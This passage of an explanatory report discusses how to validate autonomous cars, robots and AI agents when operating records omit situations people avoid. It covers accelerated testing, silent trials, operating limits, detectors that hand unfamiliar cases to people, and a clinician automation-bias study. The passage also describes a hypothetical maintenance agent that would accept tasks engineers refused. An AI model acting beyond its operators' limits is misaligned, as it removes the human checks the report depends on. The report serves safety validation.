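In a simulation of a two-lane motorway, the car crashed in about 1 in 310 accelerated tests, each 400 metres long, compared with about 1 in 6.3 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. Each crash in the accelerated tests therefore counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. To estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, the researchers needed 91,000 accelerated tests on average, instead of 190 million ordinary ones.

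They also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer fed it virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

Feng and colleagues checked the method by running about 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The weighted results matched those tests on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the speeds at impact, which is strong evidence that the weighting works. But both sets of tests used the same traffic model, so the match does not show that the model contains everything a car will meet.

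A situation the model leaves out has *P*(*x*) = 0, so it adds nothing to the estimate however dangerous it is. Suppose a car would meet a flood on one in a million of those 400-metre stretches and crash every time. The true crash rate would be more than seven times the estimate, and more accelerated tests would not reveal the difference. Feng and colleagues modelled mainly the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. They suggest using more driving data and expert knowledge to add weather and other conditions. For a road that drivers avoid, the driving data would not help, so an expert would have to supply both the situation and its frequency.

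*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing cars before a large-scale release in accelerated traffic and with a set of fixed tests similar to a driving test for people. The tests are meant to measure whether a car keeps out of danger as well as how it reacts to danger. For example, a car that does not linger in another driver's blind spot is less likely to have that driver cut in front of it. The proposed approach would test such early action directly, which a test that begins with the cut-in cannot do.

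Liu and colleagues also caution against concentrating on rare events. They cite a study in which more than 90% of automated cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Ordinary driving needs thorough testing. But automated cars do most of their driving in ordinary conditions, partly because their operating limits keep them there, so the figure does not show that unusual conditions are safe for them.

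### Blind spots that test designers share

All these methods rely on people to decide what a test can vary. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Human Test Scenario Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, warn that test plans follow human categories, such as a child on a painted crossing, while a learning system may categorise the world differently. In their hypothetical example, a car has learned from accidental patterns in its training data to use shirt colour to predict whether people will step into the road. A test plan might cover children of many sizes in all kinds of weather without varying shirt colour, because nobody knew that it affected the car's predictions.

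Their warning is about how machines classify what they see, but it also applies to designers' caution. Designers who drive carefully have rarely been on the wrong side of traffic cones and may not think to test how a car gets out. Adding more people with the same training, or more AI reviewers with the same documents, helps little. Krentsel and colleagues make this point about reviewing agents, which can all miss a problem if they rely on the same incomplete requirements.

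A team can avoid some of these blind spots by starting tests from the system's own failures. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) let a simulated robot attempt household and desk tasks until they had collected 629 failures, such as dropped objects and missed grasps. In some of these, a person took over around the moment of failure and finished the task. They trained the robot on 2,320 of these recoveries, then restarted it from failures it had not trained on.

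In the main test, the trained robot recovered 29.4 percentage points more often than one that had received the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. But when it started tasks normally, its success rate was 30.0 points lower than the original robot's. Mixing ordinary demonstrations into the training reduced the loss to 16.5 points, though most of that benefit disappeared when the robot had less time to finish. The results for normal starts are exploratory, and one person performed all the recoveries. Even so, the loss is large enough to justify repeating the ordinary tests after training a system on rare situations.

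This approach finds failures that no designer predicted, but only in settings that someone has built. For example, testing a robot in a simulated kitchen doesn't show how it would behave in a kitchen fire unless the simulation includes fires.

### Silent trials and gradual release

In a silent trial, nobody sees the system's choices or acts on them, so the trial puts nobody at extra risk. It shows how the system handles current data, including missing entries and late results. But people still choose the situations and act early, so the trial has the same gaps as the operating records.

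A team can learn more by giving the system requests before people have screened them. If the maintenance agent receives all 50 requests that the engineers refused and would have accepted 40, the team knows that the agent shares little of the engineers' caution, but not how those 40 tasks would have ended. In driving, a system running silently in the car could record each time it would have continued where the driver turned round. The trial can't show what would have happened next, because the car went the other way.

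The team can use the disagreements to set the first operating limits. In this case, the team would bar the agent from altering the database at the busiest hour, much as Waymo kept its cars off freeways after they had entered closed lanes. It could later relax the limit by letting the agent do a few such tasks under supervision, on systems that engineers can restore quickly. If the agent completed 59 of them without a failure, the team could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 5%. It would have to count every rescue by the supervising engineer as a failure, because otherwise the result would measure the combined performance of the agent and the engineer.

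Krentsel and colleagues recommend a similar cycle for agent-written software after release. People look for unacceptable behaviour, limit its effects and use what they learn to revise the requirements and tests. With this approach, the team discovers some situations only when they occur in service, so it should begin where mistakes are easy to reverse.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Operating limits cover only the situations that somebody has listed. For other situations, a developer can add a detector that flags cases unlike those in the records and passes them to a person. According to Patrikar and colleagues, methods that measure a driving system's uncertainty are good at picking out scenes far from its safe driving data. These methods do not show what would happen if the car acted differently, which a safety judgement often needs.

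Suppose a detector catches 90% of the avoided tasks in the maintenance example and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million tasks, it would send engineers 4,500 avoided tasks and 9,950 ordinary ones. The agent's failures would fall from about 270 to about 45, but roughly two in three alerts would be false. If the detector caught only half of the avoided tasks, the agent would still fail about 145 times.

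The developer cannot learn from the records which of these figures to expect. The team has to test the detector on staged examples, which will probably resemble situations somebody already thought of. The system must also respond properly to an alert. In April 2026, Waymo's car detected the flood but only slowed down.

### Handing cases back to people

A developer may assume that people will handle the returned cases as well as they would have without the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination.

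Clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 of them saw all the AI's predictions. For the other 134 clinicians, the researchers withheld some predictions and instead showed a message that the model "defers to you". About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. The table covers only decisions for which the AI's prediction was one the researchers had chosen to withhold.

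| Result | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. For every 1,000 needed treatments, clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained missed about 110 more than clinicians working without AI. The clinicians who were told had all confirmed beforehand that the abstention message did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it that way, or that the conditions the AI did mention came to mind more easily.

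The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison. Written cases also lack the pressure of a ward. But the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to withhold, which no real detector can do. Among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, the share of missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points, compared with 13 points among the others. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also differed in age, sex and profession.

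A validation team should therefore measure how people perform on cases that the system hands back, rather than use a figure from people working alone. A person who would have refused a task at the start may receive it halfway through, with the car already past the cones or the database half changed. If possible, the system should hand a case back before it takes steps that are hard to undo.

### What UL 4600 asks for

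UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The standard's list of pitfalls can prompt a team to consider hazards it would otherwise overlook. A safety case is a natural place to state which situations people avoid, how the team looked for them and what evidence covers each one. The team still has to find those situations and gather the evidence, and the argument can look complete only because its writers all missed the same situation.

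Liu and colleagues count UL 4600 among the standards that focus on the vehicle's own functions and cover too little of how it behaves in traffic. This criticism seems too broad, since UL 4600 also addresses the lack of a human operator, but a safety case does not replace a measured failure rate.

### Corrections for each form of avoidance

The methods complement one another, because a method that finds one form of avoidance may miss another.

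| Correction | Situations people avoid entirely | Early action | Work people keep from a tool | Tasks people decline or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Find those people remember | Miss unnoticed habits | Find reasons for distrust | Find reasons for refusal |
| Near-miss reports | Seldom help | Capture dangers that someone noticed and reported | Seldom help | Capture some tasks stopped in time |
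| Hazard analysis | Finds them if the team lists the right conditions | Can list precautions the system needs | Can question the tool's assumed uses | Can ask what would follow if the task went on |
| Constraint inference | Finds attractive options that nobody took | Works only if the records include the action | Needs a record of when the tool was available | Needs a record of requests |
| Log of decisions not to act | Counts opportunities that someone noticed | Misses unnoticed habits | Counts occasions when people chose not to use it | Counts refusals and reasons |
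| Simulation and staged tests | Cover what the team can build | Show results without human help | Can give the tool the work people withheld | Can continue from where the person stopped |
| Crash reports | Cover those that careless people enter | Show some cases where nobody acted in time | Help only if the tool's use is on record | Seldom help |
| Accelerated testing | Leaves out kinds that nobody modelled | Can test whether the system keeps out of danger | Covers only modelled conditions | Covers only modelled conditions |
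| Silent trial | Leaves the gap in place | Leaves people's early action in place | Can run the tool on all the work | Shows whether the system would have accepted |
| Operating limits | Keep the system out of listed ones | Can require a listed precaution | Can keep the same work from the system | Can require the same refusals |
| Detection and handing back | Help if the system recognises them in time | Help only if the alert comes early enough | Can return unfamiliar work to people | Can copy a refusal, but people may miss more |
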